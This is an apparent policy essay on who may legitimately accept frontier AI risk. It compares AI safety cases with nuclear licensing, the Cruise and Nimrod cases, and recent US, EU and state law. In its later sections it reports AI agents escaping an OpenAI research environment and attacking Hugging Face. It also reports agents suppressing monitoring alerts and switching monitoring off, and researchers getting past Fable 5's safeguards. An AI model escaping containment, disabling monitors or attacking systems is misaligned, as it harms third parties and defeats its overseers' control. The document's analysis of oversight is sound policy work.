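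Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a public authority that can legally restrict what a bank does without the bank's consent.

Giving METR a veto over releases would protect people better than the present arrangement, because METR does not profit from them. But a private nonprofit would then decide how much danger everyone else should live with. Voters did not choose METR, and the people exposed to the risk cannot replace it. METR's expertise is a good reason to believe it about whether a company's tests and safeguards work. That expertise does not entitle METR, or the developer's own experts, to decide how much risk other people should accept.

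METR did not choose a limit for acceptable risk. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", using Anthropic's own words and, like Anthropic, giving no number. Anthropic had not said how much risk would be too much, so METR had no limit to check the model against. If a legislature or regulator set that limit, a reviewer could say whether a model met it, and a developer that released the model could point to a standard it had not written for itself.

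## How older industries opened safety cases to the public

In British nuclear power, a public regulator decides whether a safety case is good enough, and it judges every operator against its published risk levels. The regulator also publishes much of what it concludes, but operators have usually kept the safety cases private. In France, a public institute has experimented with letting local people read more of the documents.

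### Who writes and who judges a nuclear safety case

The company that holds the licence for a nuclear site is responsible for its safety case, even if contractors write parts of it. *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), a guide for inspectors at the nuclear regulator ONR, describes how a typical company checks the document. One group writes it, another verifies it, people who had no part in the work review it, and the company's nuclear safety committee considers the result. If ONR then finds a serious fault, its inspectors want to know why these checks missed it.

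Inspectors also look at the conditions in which people wrote the safety case. ONR lists commercial pressure, tight schedules and incentive schemes among the known causes of poor safety cases, and tells inspectors to ask whether managers are willing to delay a project when problems come up. A nuclear inspector who heard a complaint like David Robinson's about rushed launches would have good reason to investigate it.

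The regulator's judgement has legal force. As HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) explains, an operator needs a licence before it can start building, and inspectors can then require it to get their consent for each important step. When an operator shuts a reactor down for its periodic inspection, it cannot start it again until they agree. An operator that wants to run an old plant beyond an agreed period has to review it against modern standards and justify keeping it open. (HSE, the Health and Safety Executive, regulated nuclear sites at the time. ONR does so now.)

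### What the British public can see

In 1992 the MP Simon Hughes asked the government to publish the safety case for Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister replied that the operator, Nuclear Electric, was responsible for the document, so the decision to publish was the company's. The minister added that the regulator would publish its own findings, as it had already done for five other stations of the same generation.

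People living near Trawsfynydd could therefore learn the inspectors' conclusions, but they had no right to see the argument the inspectors had judged. The position is almost reversed for frontier AI, where Anthropic publishes its own argument but METR has sometimes needed the company's permission to publish its opinion of it. Trawsfynydd's residents had less to read, but the inspectors who wrote the findings did not depend on the operator's goodwill.

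British practice has since become more open. ONR's *Policy for openness and transparency* (2023) sets a presumption that ONR will disclose the information it holds, and anyone can request that information under the Freedom of Information Act. ONR may still withhold material that would help terrorists, prejudice enforcement or reveal commercial secrets. It may also withhold information that people could misunderstand in a way that puts them at risk, particularly in an emergency. It has to explain any refusal and, unlike an AI developer redacting its own risk report, it has to apply exemptions that Parliament wrote.

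The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) informs the public about its decisions, discusses them at local meetings, and sometimes consults people formally. But it decides individual safety questions on technical grounds, as the law requires, so residents cannot vote down a safety case. They have more chance to influence the general principles that inspectors apply to every site, because ONR normally consults on revisions to them.

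Access to information does not help much if people cannot assess it. In a meeting minuted by ONR, a member of the campaign group Stop Hinkley described a scientific paper the group had received about very high tides expected in 2026 and 2027. The group did not have the expertise to review the paper, so it had sent a copy to ONR's inspector. This was sensible, but it meant that a group trying to hold the industry to account had to ask the regulator to interpret the evidence.

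### A risk limit that no operator wrote

Britain's published risk levels came out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor proposed for the Suffolk coast, which ran from January 1983 to March 1985. Layfield (1987), in *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, reported on the plant's radiological risks and on criticism of the criteria for judging them. He concluded that people had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation, and that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

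Some experts opposed this. HSE recalls that they thought the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for most people, or that public discussion would only stir up objections to things that did not really bother anyone. HSE answered that many people were already worried, and that the final judgement on whether a risk is tolerable belongs partly to the people who bear it. It published its first version in February 1988, invited comments and published them all.

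HSE published the document too late to affect Sizewell B, which the government had already approved. But at the next big inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, the inspector, Michael Barnes, examined it closely. His review led to a stricter benchmark for new nuclear plants than for old ones, and HSE issued a revised edition in 1992. Publication let people outside both the industry and the regulator challenge the standard, and it changed as a result.

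HSE distinguished between tolerable and acceptable risks. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly and will keep reducing it. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. HSE therefore used two boundaries. Risks above the upper one are too high to justify in ordinary circumstances, and risks below the lower one are so small that the regulator need not ask for improvements. The operator has to keep reducing any risk between them until further measures would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Engineers call this making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

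ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft that ONR put out for consultation, repeats the figures for individuals and adds figures for large accidents:

| Yearly risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Radiation accident at one site that kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

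The invented example shows why the last row matters. Each resident's yearly chance of dying is about 1 in 600 million, far below the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable. But the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, ten times higher than the upper boundary for a nuclear accident that kills only 100 people. A developer could publish only the first figure, which is accurate, and make an unacceptable risk look trivial.

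The boundaries are less rigid than they look in the table. ONR uses them to decide where inspectors should concentrate, and the legal duty is to make risks ALARP. An old plant above an upper boundary may keep running for a while if its operator can show that no reasonable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Even so, the framework would require more of Anthropic than the company's own wording does. If the risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible", it falls at best into the middle region, where Anthropic would have to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further.

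### Who may change the limit

The British government is now changing how regulators apply these levels. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (November 2025) called the regulatory culture overly conservative and argued that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define tolerable risk. Ministers accepted the principle. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), they promised an expert panel to define the terms for the nuclear industry and a new law to say what "grossly disproportionate" means. They also plan to give ONR a legal objective to further the government's goals on economic growth, climate and national security.

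In July 2026, ONR began consulting on new principles, which it planned to publish by the end of the year. It proposed that inspectors stop seeking improvements once the radiation dose to people outside a site was below 0.1 millisieverts a year, five times the existing threshold of 0.02 (ONR, 2026). The government had called the existing threshold overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The proposed threshold is still small, at about 4% of that average, but this comparison is not enough to show that it is tolerable, because people want risks imposed by others to be much lower than risks they choose, as HSE pointed out in 1992.

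In *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*, barristers at 39 Essex Chambers in London raise a more basic objection. They argue that treating caution as inefficiency could shift the baseline for acceptable risk. They also point out that regulators such as ONR work at arm's length from ministers to protect safety decisions from political pressure.

The Taskforce and the barristers are each right about a different part of the decision. Ministers answer to voters, so they have a better claim than ONR's engineers to decide how much risk the country should bear in return for more electricity. But they also want reactors built quickly, which is a good reason not to let them judge whether a particular plant meets the limit. The same division of responsibility would suit AI, because a government may be as keen on growth as any developer.

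ONR at least showed its old and new figures side by side and gave everyone eight weeks to object before it adopted the new ones. Anthropic did not have to consult anyone before it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Still, ONR's consultation involved the public only in a limited way. ONR asked 31 questions, many of them on technical matters such as whether the new values "better reflect the graded approach", but it never asked outright how much risk people would tolerate.

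### Reading the safety case in France

French law requires a local information commission at every nuclear site. Elected officials make up at least half of its members, and environmental groups, trade unions and people with relevant expertise each provide at least a tenth. The commission monitors the site and keeps local people informed. After a national debate in 2005 about a new type of reactor, the electricity company EDF signed an agreement that gave the commission at Flamanville, in Normandy, access to the new reactor's entire safety case. Confidentiality rules would normally have prevented this.

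IRSN, the public institute that advised France's nuclear regulator, ran two pilot projects in 2009 and 2010 to find out whether giving stakeholders access to expertise could lead to a useful technical discussion. *Implementing Stakeholders' Access to Expertise* (Gilli and Charron, 2012) describes the projects from inside the institute. IRSN could not publicly discuss a review that was still under way, so it chose two finished reviews that would help participants prepare for later ones.

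One pilot covered the ten-yearly safety review of France's 34 reactors of the 900-megawatt type. The participants came from the national association of local commissions and the commissions at Gravelines, Fessenheim, Dampierre and Le Blayais. Fessenheim's commission had hired a group of scientists called GSIEN as independent experts. IRSN gave GSIEN its full, unpublished assessment after the group accepted a confidentiality clause. For everyone else, IRSN wrote a 30-page public report that explained the review and summarised its position.

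Over the following months, the participants chose the subjects that mattered most to them, including severe accidents, ageing equipment and human error. The project ended with a public meeting in Paris in November 2010, which about 35 people from ten commissions attended. The regulator, EDF, IRSN and the local commissions all gave presentations. Some attendees later organised public meetings or independent studies of their local reactors.

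The other pilot covered the dismantling of a workshop at La Hague, a plant in Normandy that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. A small group from the local commission had already studied the application and sent the operator, Areva, 15 questions. Areva now gave commission members the complete file. IRSN first offered the group a slide presentation of its assessment, but the group asked for the report itself. They received it without its annexes and references, and agreed to keep it confidential. Over four meetings, IRSN's specialists explained their position and the group questioned them.

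IRSN had planned a public meeting here too, but the commission's board cancelled it, thinking it would confuse people more than help them. Neither the operator nor the regulator had blocked it. Local representatives can evidently be as cautious about public debate as companies are, so including them in discussions does not guarantee that the information will reach the wider public.

Neither pilot could change the decision it examined, because IRSN had already completed both reviews. Gilli and Charron acknowledge that people most need access while a review is still open, and suggest that IRSN could then explain the process and answer technical questions without revealing its own position. Still, they report that the La Hague group used what it had learned to study the next dismantling application, and that IRSN's specialists came to see some subjects differently after hearing local concerns.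 This is the institute's own account, and it does not measure whether anyone's trust in the decisions changed.

The arrangement at Fessenheim is still the part of the experiment most useful for AI. The people exposed to the risk chose an expert, who read the confidential assessment and could advise them on it without publishing it. METR also reads confidential material, but the company under review invites it to do so.

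### The Nimrod safety case

Access for outsiders would achieve little if the people inside an organisation ignored its safety case, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the safety case, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the document was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. The people working on it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they ended up just filling in forms.

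ONR draws lessons from the review for nuclear inspectors. The Ministry of Defence's process appeared robust, but organisational and cultural problems undermined it, above all the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Flight crew and maintenance staff knew the aircraft best but had no part in writing or reviewing its safety case. Nobody had updated the safety case after an earlier incident that should have been a warning.

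A good safety record is evidence, and Anthropic is entitled to cite that of its earlier models, but the Nimrod aircraft also had a good record before one caught fire. Engineers who use a model every day or read the alerts from its monitors are often best placed to notice a gap in the developer's safety case. The developer can give all of them the unredacted version without revealing anything to competitors.

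Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written by the organisation itself. British nuclear policy is moving in a similar direction. The UK government complains that safety cases have become excessively detailed, and wants companies to stop hiring consultancies to write them for the regulator's benefit. ONR now describes them as "primarily intended for operators, not regulators". Its draft principles would also require authors to disclose when AI has substantially influenced the content.

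A published safety case can't easily double as an explanation to the public, because operators need exact limits and maintenance rules, while residents want to know how bad an accident could be and who decided that the risk was worth taking. IRSN therefore wrote a separate 30-page report for the public. AI developers could do the same instead of expecting one document to satisfy engineers, reviewers and everyone else.

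### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said the staff had shown video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to show it all but had probably had internet trouble, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

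On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars without a human driver on board. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the United States, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with federal safety officials and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

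The missing facts only partly explain what followed, because the department had two reasons for the suspension and the robotaxi business was already losing a great deal of money. But they turned an accident that another driver had started into a question about whether officials could believe anything Cruise told them. The department could act on that question because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas METR has no such power over an AI company.

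### What carries over to AI

Much of this practice could carry over to AI. A government could hold every developer to the same published limit on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and explain in plain language how it chose the figure. A reviewer could publish its findings without the developer's consent. A parliamentary committee could choose an expert to read the unredacted safety case, as Fessenheim's commission did. To influence the decision, the expert would need to read it before the model is released.

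A licensing regulator is harder to copy. ONR can refuse consent before anything dangerous happens, and its inspectors can demand documents that a company would rather keep private. An AI company could voluntarily copy almost every other part of the system, but only a government can create a regulator with the power to overrule the company, by passing a law.

Nuclear power also has the advantage of a fixed site. *Too Close To Home* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the test ONR uses to keep new reactors away from large populations. The test counts the people living in rings and slices around the site, out to 30 kilometres, and gives more weight to those closest because they would receive a higher dose. A fixed site also makes it fairly clear who should sit on a local commission. An AI model has no comparable local population, since a person harmed with its help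 could live on another continent, under a government that had no part in approving the model.

The biggest technical difference is in measurement. Nuclear engineers can collect failure rates for pumps and valves, combine them into an estimate for the whole plant, and make cautious assumptions where data are missing. HSE admitted that this still relies heavily on expert judgement. It also warned that backup systems may fail together, because separate teams writing software for the same task sometimes make the same mistakes. AI developers have no comparable record of failures. If a legislature adopted the nuclear limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, nobody could yet show reliably whether a frontier model met it.

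Regulators could still act before they could measure the risk. HSE noted that where a numerical level is not practical, a regulator can set a written standard or design target instead, and tighten it as technology improves. For AI, such a standard might require automatic monitoring of every internal use of a model, with end-to-end tests of the system. Anthropic's own report shows that it had not met that standard when it released Opus 4.6, and an inspector could have confirmed this without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

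## How governments have treated developers' safety arguments

No government has yet created a licensing regulator for AI like Britain's nuclear one. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make developers explain how they manage severe risks, but none of these laws requires developers to wait for permission. In June 2026, the US federal government used export rules to force two models out of use and did not publish its reasons. In November, California sued OpenAI, partly over what the company had told the public about safety.

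### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

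The Act leaves the form of the assessment open, so most large developers rely on a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, because following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework with criteria for deciding which risks it will accept. It then writes a report on each model, explaining in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much safety margin is left and what would make the explanation fail. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. This is close to a safety case, and it includes some of what Lazar finds missing from a mere justification.

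The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the European market, but does not have to approve it before release. If the office's staff are not convinced, the Commission can demand more information, test the model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

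The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A signatory has to publish only summaries of its framework and reports, with commercially sensitive material removed if it chooses, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The fullest argument produced under any of these laws therefore goes to officials in confidence, as nuclear safety cases did in Britain. The developer still chooses what level of risk is acceptable. Officials can challenge that choice, but European legislators have not given them a figure to compare it with.

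### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

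When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The company also sends assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and these stay confidential. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

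SB 53 doesn't require anyone to show that a model is safe enough. The hypothetical developer could comply by publishing its framework and a summary of its estimates, without defending 1 in 10,000 as an acceptable yearly risk. No official would review the estimates before the launch.

New York came closer to setting a limit. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" is vague, but it would have let a court reject a developer's judgement of how much risk was acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

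| Law | Who receives the developer's reasons | What the developer must publish | Official power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and safety chapter of the code | The AI Office, in full | Summaries, where they help to manage systemic risk | No approval beforehand; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
| California's SB 53 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | None; the attorney general can sue over breaches |
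| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | None; the attorney general can sue over breaches |

The two American laws make it harder for a company to quietly drop its own rules, as it could under a purely voluntary framework. Anthropic could still replace a promise to pause with something weaker, but it would now be legally required to publish and justify the change. The company still decides how strict its rules are.

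### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains, the order called for classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". It asked developers of those models to give the government 30 days to examine them before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute.

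Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, while Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards that anyone could use. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and the order covered its own foreign employees. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nineteen days.

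The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it do cybersecurity work that Anthropic had tried to block. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* quotes Anthropic's published claim that these safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". One successful bypass does not refute that claim, because the most effective safeguards so far could still be bypassed. But an official could not have judged from the claim whether the remaining danger was acceptable.

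Anthropic responded publicly that other models on the market could do the same things and that defenders routinely did such work. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter. Officials disclosed no specific threat. They could have answered this argument about marginal risk by saying, for example, that Fable 5 made the attacks easier or that the other models were also too dangerous. The closest they came to giving a reason was in Politico, where an anonymous White House official said the government had turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. This complaint about Anthropic's cooperation doesn't explain what the model might have done.

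The terms for restoring access did not address Anthropic's argument either. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. These conditions may be sensible, but an outsider can't tell from them whether Fable 5 was any safer on 1 July than on 12 June. The Commerce Department often explains its export restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it negotiated this agreement in private.

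Anthropic's safety argument may have mattered in private. Officials and the company evidently talked for hours, and the Commerce Department had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release. Officials also had a decent reason for some secrecy, since describing a working bypass would help people use it. But that reason gets weaker once a company has fixed the problem, and it never prevented the government from saying how much risk it would tolerate.

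Export controls were also a poor match for the danger. They cover foreigners and foreign uses, but an American could have used the same bypass to attack an American hospital. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a strained fit. It notes that the Trump administration had itself rescinded, in May 2025, the rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

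Secrecy caused a further problem because the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's decision in March to label the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the decision followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds, so it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Published reasons would have given people a way to tell. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though very critical of the administration, concedes that another government might have done the same and that the action may have been legitimate. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was without knowing the government's reasons.

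### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested in mid-June that the Fable 5 ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and that they had asked for the limit. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", since the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

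The Center for American Progress's detailed account of these events mentions no public explanation from the government for the limit or for lifting it. Officials may have used the twelve days to check OpenAI's safeguards and been satisfied, or they may have found nothing and run out of objections. A reader of OpenAI's safety documents could not tell which happened, or whether officials had read the documents.

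OpenAI agreed to the request, so the limit was formally voluntary, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models. Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's analysis, concludes that the June events together amount to licensing in practice. That seems right about the effect on companies, but a real licensing system would also have a known test that applicants can try to pass.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's without anyone finding out why.

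Some of the secrecy is defensible, because a published list of the exact cyber tasks that trigger a review could help a developer train its model to fail them, and might point attackers to useful skills. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that the trigger could be either a public number or a classified assessment, but argues that either should serve only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reporting and a way to update the criteria. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the pass mark, its deadlines and the name of the official responsible.

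Secret thresholds also make published safety cases less useful. The federal government may now have a secret limit on acceptable risk. If it does, a developer cannot show the public that its model meets that limit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

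- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

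The accord created no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Coverage of it describes no penalty for breaking it and no duty to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text leaves open putting the measures into law later.

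An outside auditor under the accord assesses whether controls work as intended, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe enough. If the hypothetical developer intends its safeguards to stop 99% of serious attackers, and an auditor confirms that they do, the developer passes even though the yearly risk is still 1 in 10,000. Nobody in the four layers has to ask whether people outside the company should accept that risk. The highest authority in the arrangement is the board committee, whose directors answer to the company.

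*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord has had some practical effect. In November, OpenAI linked its agreements with four outside assessors to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those assessors will publish findings, which the accord does not appear to require, so OpenAI could presumably let its next assessors publish less without breaking its promise to the government.

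### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual safeguards removed, in a flawed environment.

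The state claims in its complaint that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers fraudulent as well as unlawful and unfair business practices, and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements, but it mostly addresses catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company is far smaller.

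The state treats some of OpenAI's published safety statements as part of the alleged wrong. It says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. If that is true, people who relied on the assurances had a false picture of the danger.

California is using some of OpenAI's own safety disclosures as evidence that its models were dangerous. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cited research the company published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they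 become more capable. Both are the kind of candid publication that safety researchers ask for. The most quoted number in the case, more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, also came from a candid disclosure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself reported these cases to the attorney general and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

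OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state had singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He pointed to a detailed technical report and an independent report that OpenAI had published since the attack. The state is much less impressed by such documents and complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's staff several times.

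A court can obtain evidence about that disagreement that readers of published reports cannot. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side can make the other hand over evidence. A judge can order disclosure, whereas METR has to negotiate for access, which OpenAI could refuse. The public might still learn little, because many such cases settle before trial.

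The fines would probably matter less than a court order. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for a company that was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models.

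The nuisance claim would bring a public body closer to judging acceptable risk than anything in SB 53. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society, so a judge deciding the claim would have to weigh the two. But the judge would do this after an attack, and would be considering how OpenAI tests its models rather than whether it should release one. No court has ruled on either claim.

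In October 2025, after more than a year of talks about OpenAI's plan to restructure, the same attorney general, Bonta, announced that his office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He sued the company thirteen months later. A promise to prioritise safety is very hard to enforce when nobody has defined what level of safety is sufficient.

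Other authorities are still gathering information. After the attack, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that fifteen states had joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that a group of nonprofits went further, suing several developers in November under California's unfair-practices law to stop them from developing more advanced models. If the nonprofits won, a court would in effect have set an acceptable-risk level that no legislature had voted on.

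### Legal permission or public reasons

One way to read this record is that only the law can make a deployment decision legitimate, and that a safety case is just evidence for whoever the law puts in charge. This reading fits the accounts of proper authority that require someone answerable to the people at risk to approve the risk. It also fits nuclear practice, where a safety case, however good, does not entitle an operator to start a reactor.

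The events of June show that official involvement is not enough to make a deployment decision legitimate. The administration that withdrew Fable 5 was elected, unlike Anthropic or METR. But Congress had never voted on when the government may withdraw an AI model, so voters had no rule by which to judge whether officials had used the power well. If the publicity requirement applies to a company that sells a model, it applies at least as strongly to a government that can withdraw it.

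Some laws, such as California's SB 53, only require disclosure. A developer that complies with SB 53 acts legally, and it could argue that the state's legislators considered catastrophic risk and chose to let companies go ahead. This gives the developer a better claim than it would have if nobody had debated the matter. But the legislators permitted releases in general, without setting a limit on risk or approving a specific level, such as 1 in 10,000, for a particular model. They also could not approve such a risk on behalf of people in Canada or Kenya.

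The opposite view is that while there is little law on AI, deployment decisions must get most of their legitimacy from published reasons. Its defenders can say that companies are releasing models now, that legislators may take years to act, and that a company that explains its decisions at least gives others something to challenge. The California case supports this last point, because without OpenAI's reports the state would have had much less to put in its complaint, and outsiders would have known less about how often the company lost control of its agents.

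This is a good argument that developers owe the public more explanation when the law is weak. But on Lazar's account, an explanation cannot make up for a lack of legal authority.

Voluntary candour may also be hard to sustain. In September, OpenAI promised to lean towards disclosing incidents even when it was unsure they mattered. Two months later, the state quoted OpenAI's disclosures against it in court. A cautious lawyer might now advise other developers to publish less, or to write safety cases that admit fewer weaknesses. Honest companies have nothing to fear from the fraud claim, which concerns alleged false assurances, but they have more reason to worry about the nuisance claim, because a company's own warnings help to show that it could have foreseen the harm.

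A legal duty to publish reduces this problem because developers can then be penalized for silence too. SB 53 imposes such a duty for catastrophic risks. The European code requires a fuller argument but lets developers keep most of it from the public. A law could combine the two by requiring developers to publish their whole case for a release, except for dangerous details, and to show that the risk is below a limit set by the legislature.

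An American law that let officials block a model's release might have to put the burden of proof on the government. If courts treat a model's software or its outputs as speech protected by the First Amendment, a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and officials would have to justify each refusal. Safety cases instead presume that a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. Legislators could still require developers to produce a safety case, but officials who found it unconvincing would need their own evidence to block the release.

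## Whether published reasons make people accept a decision

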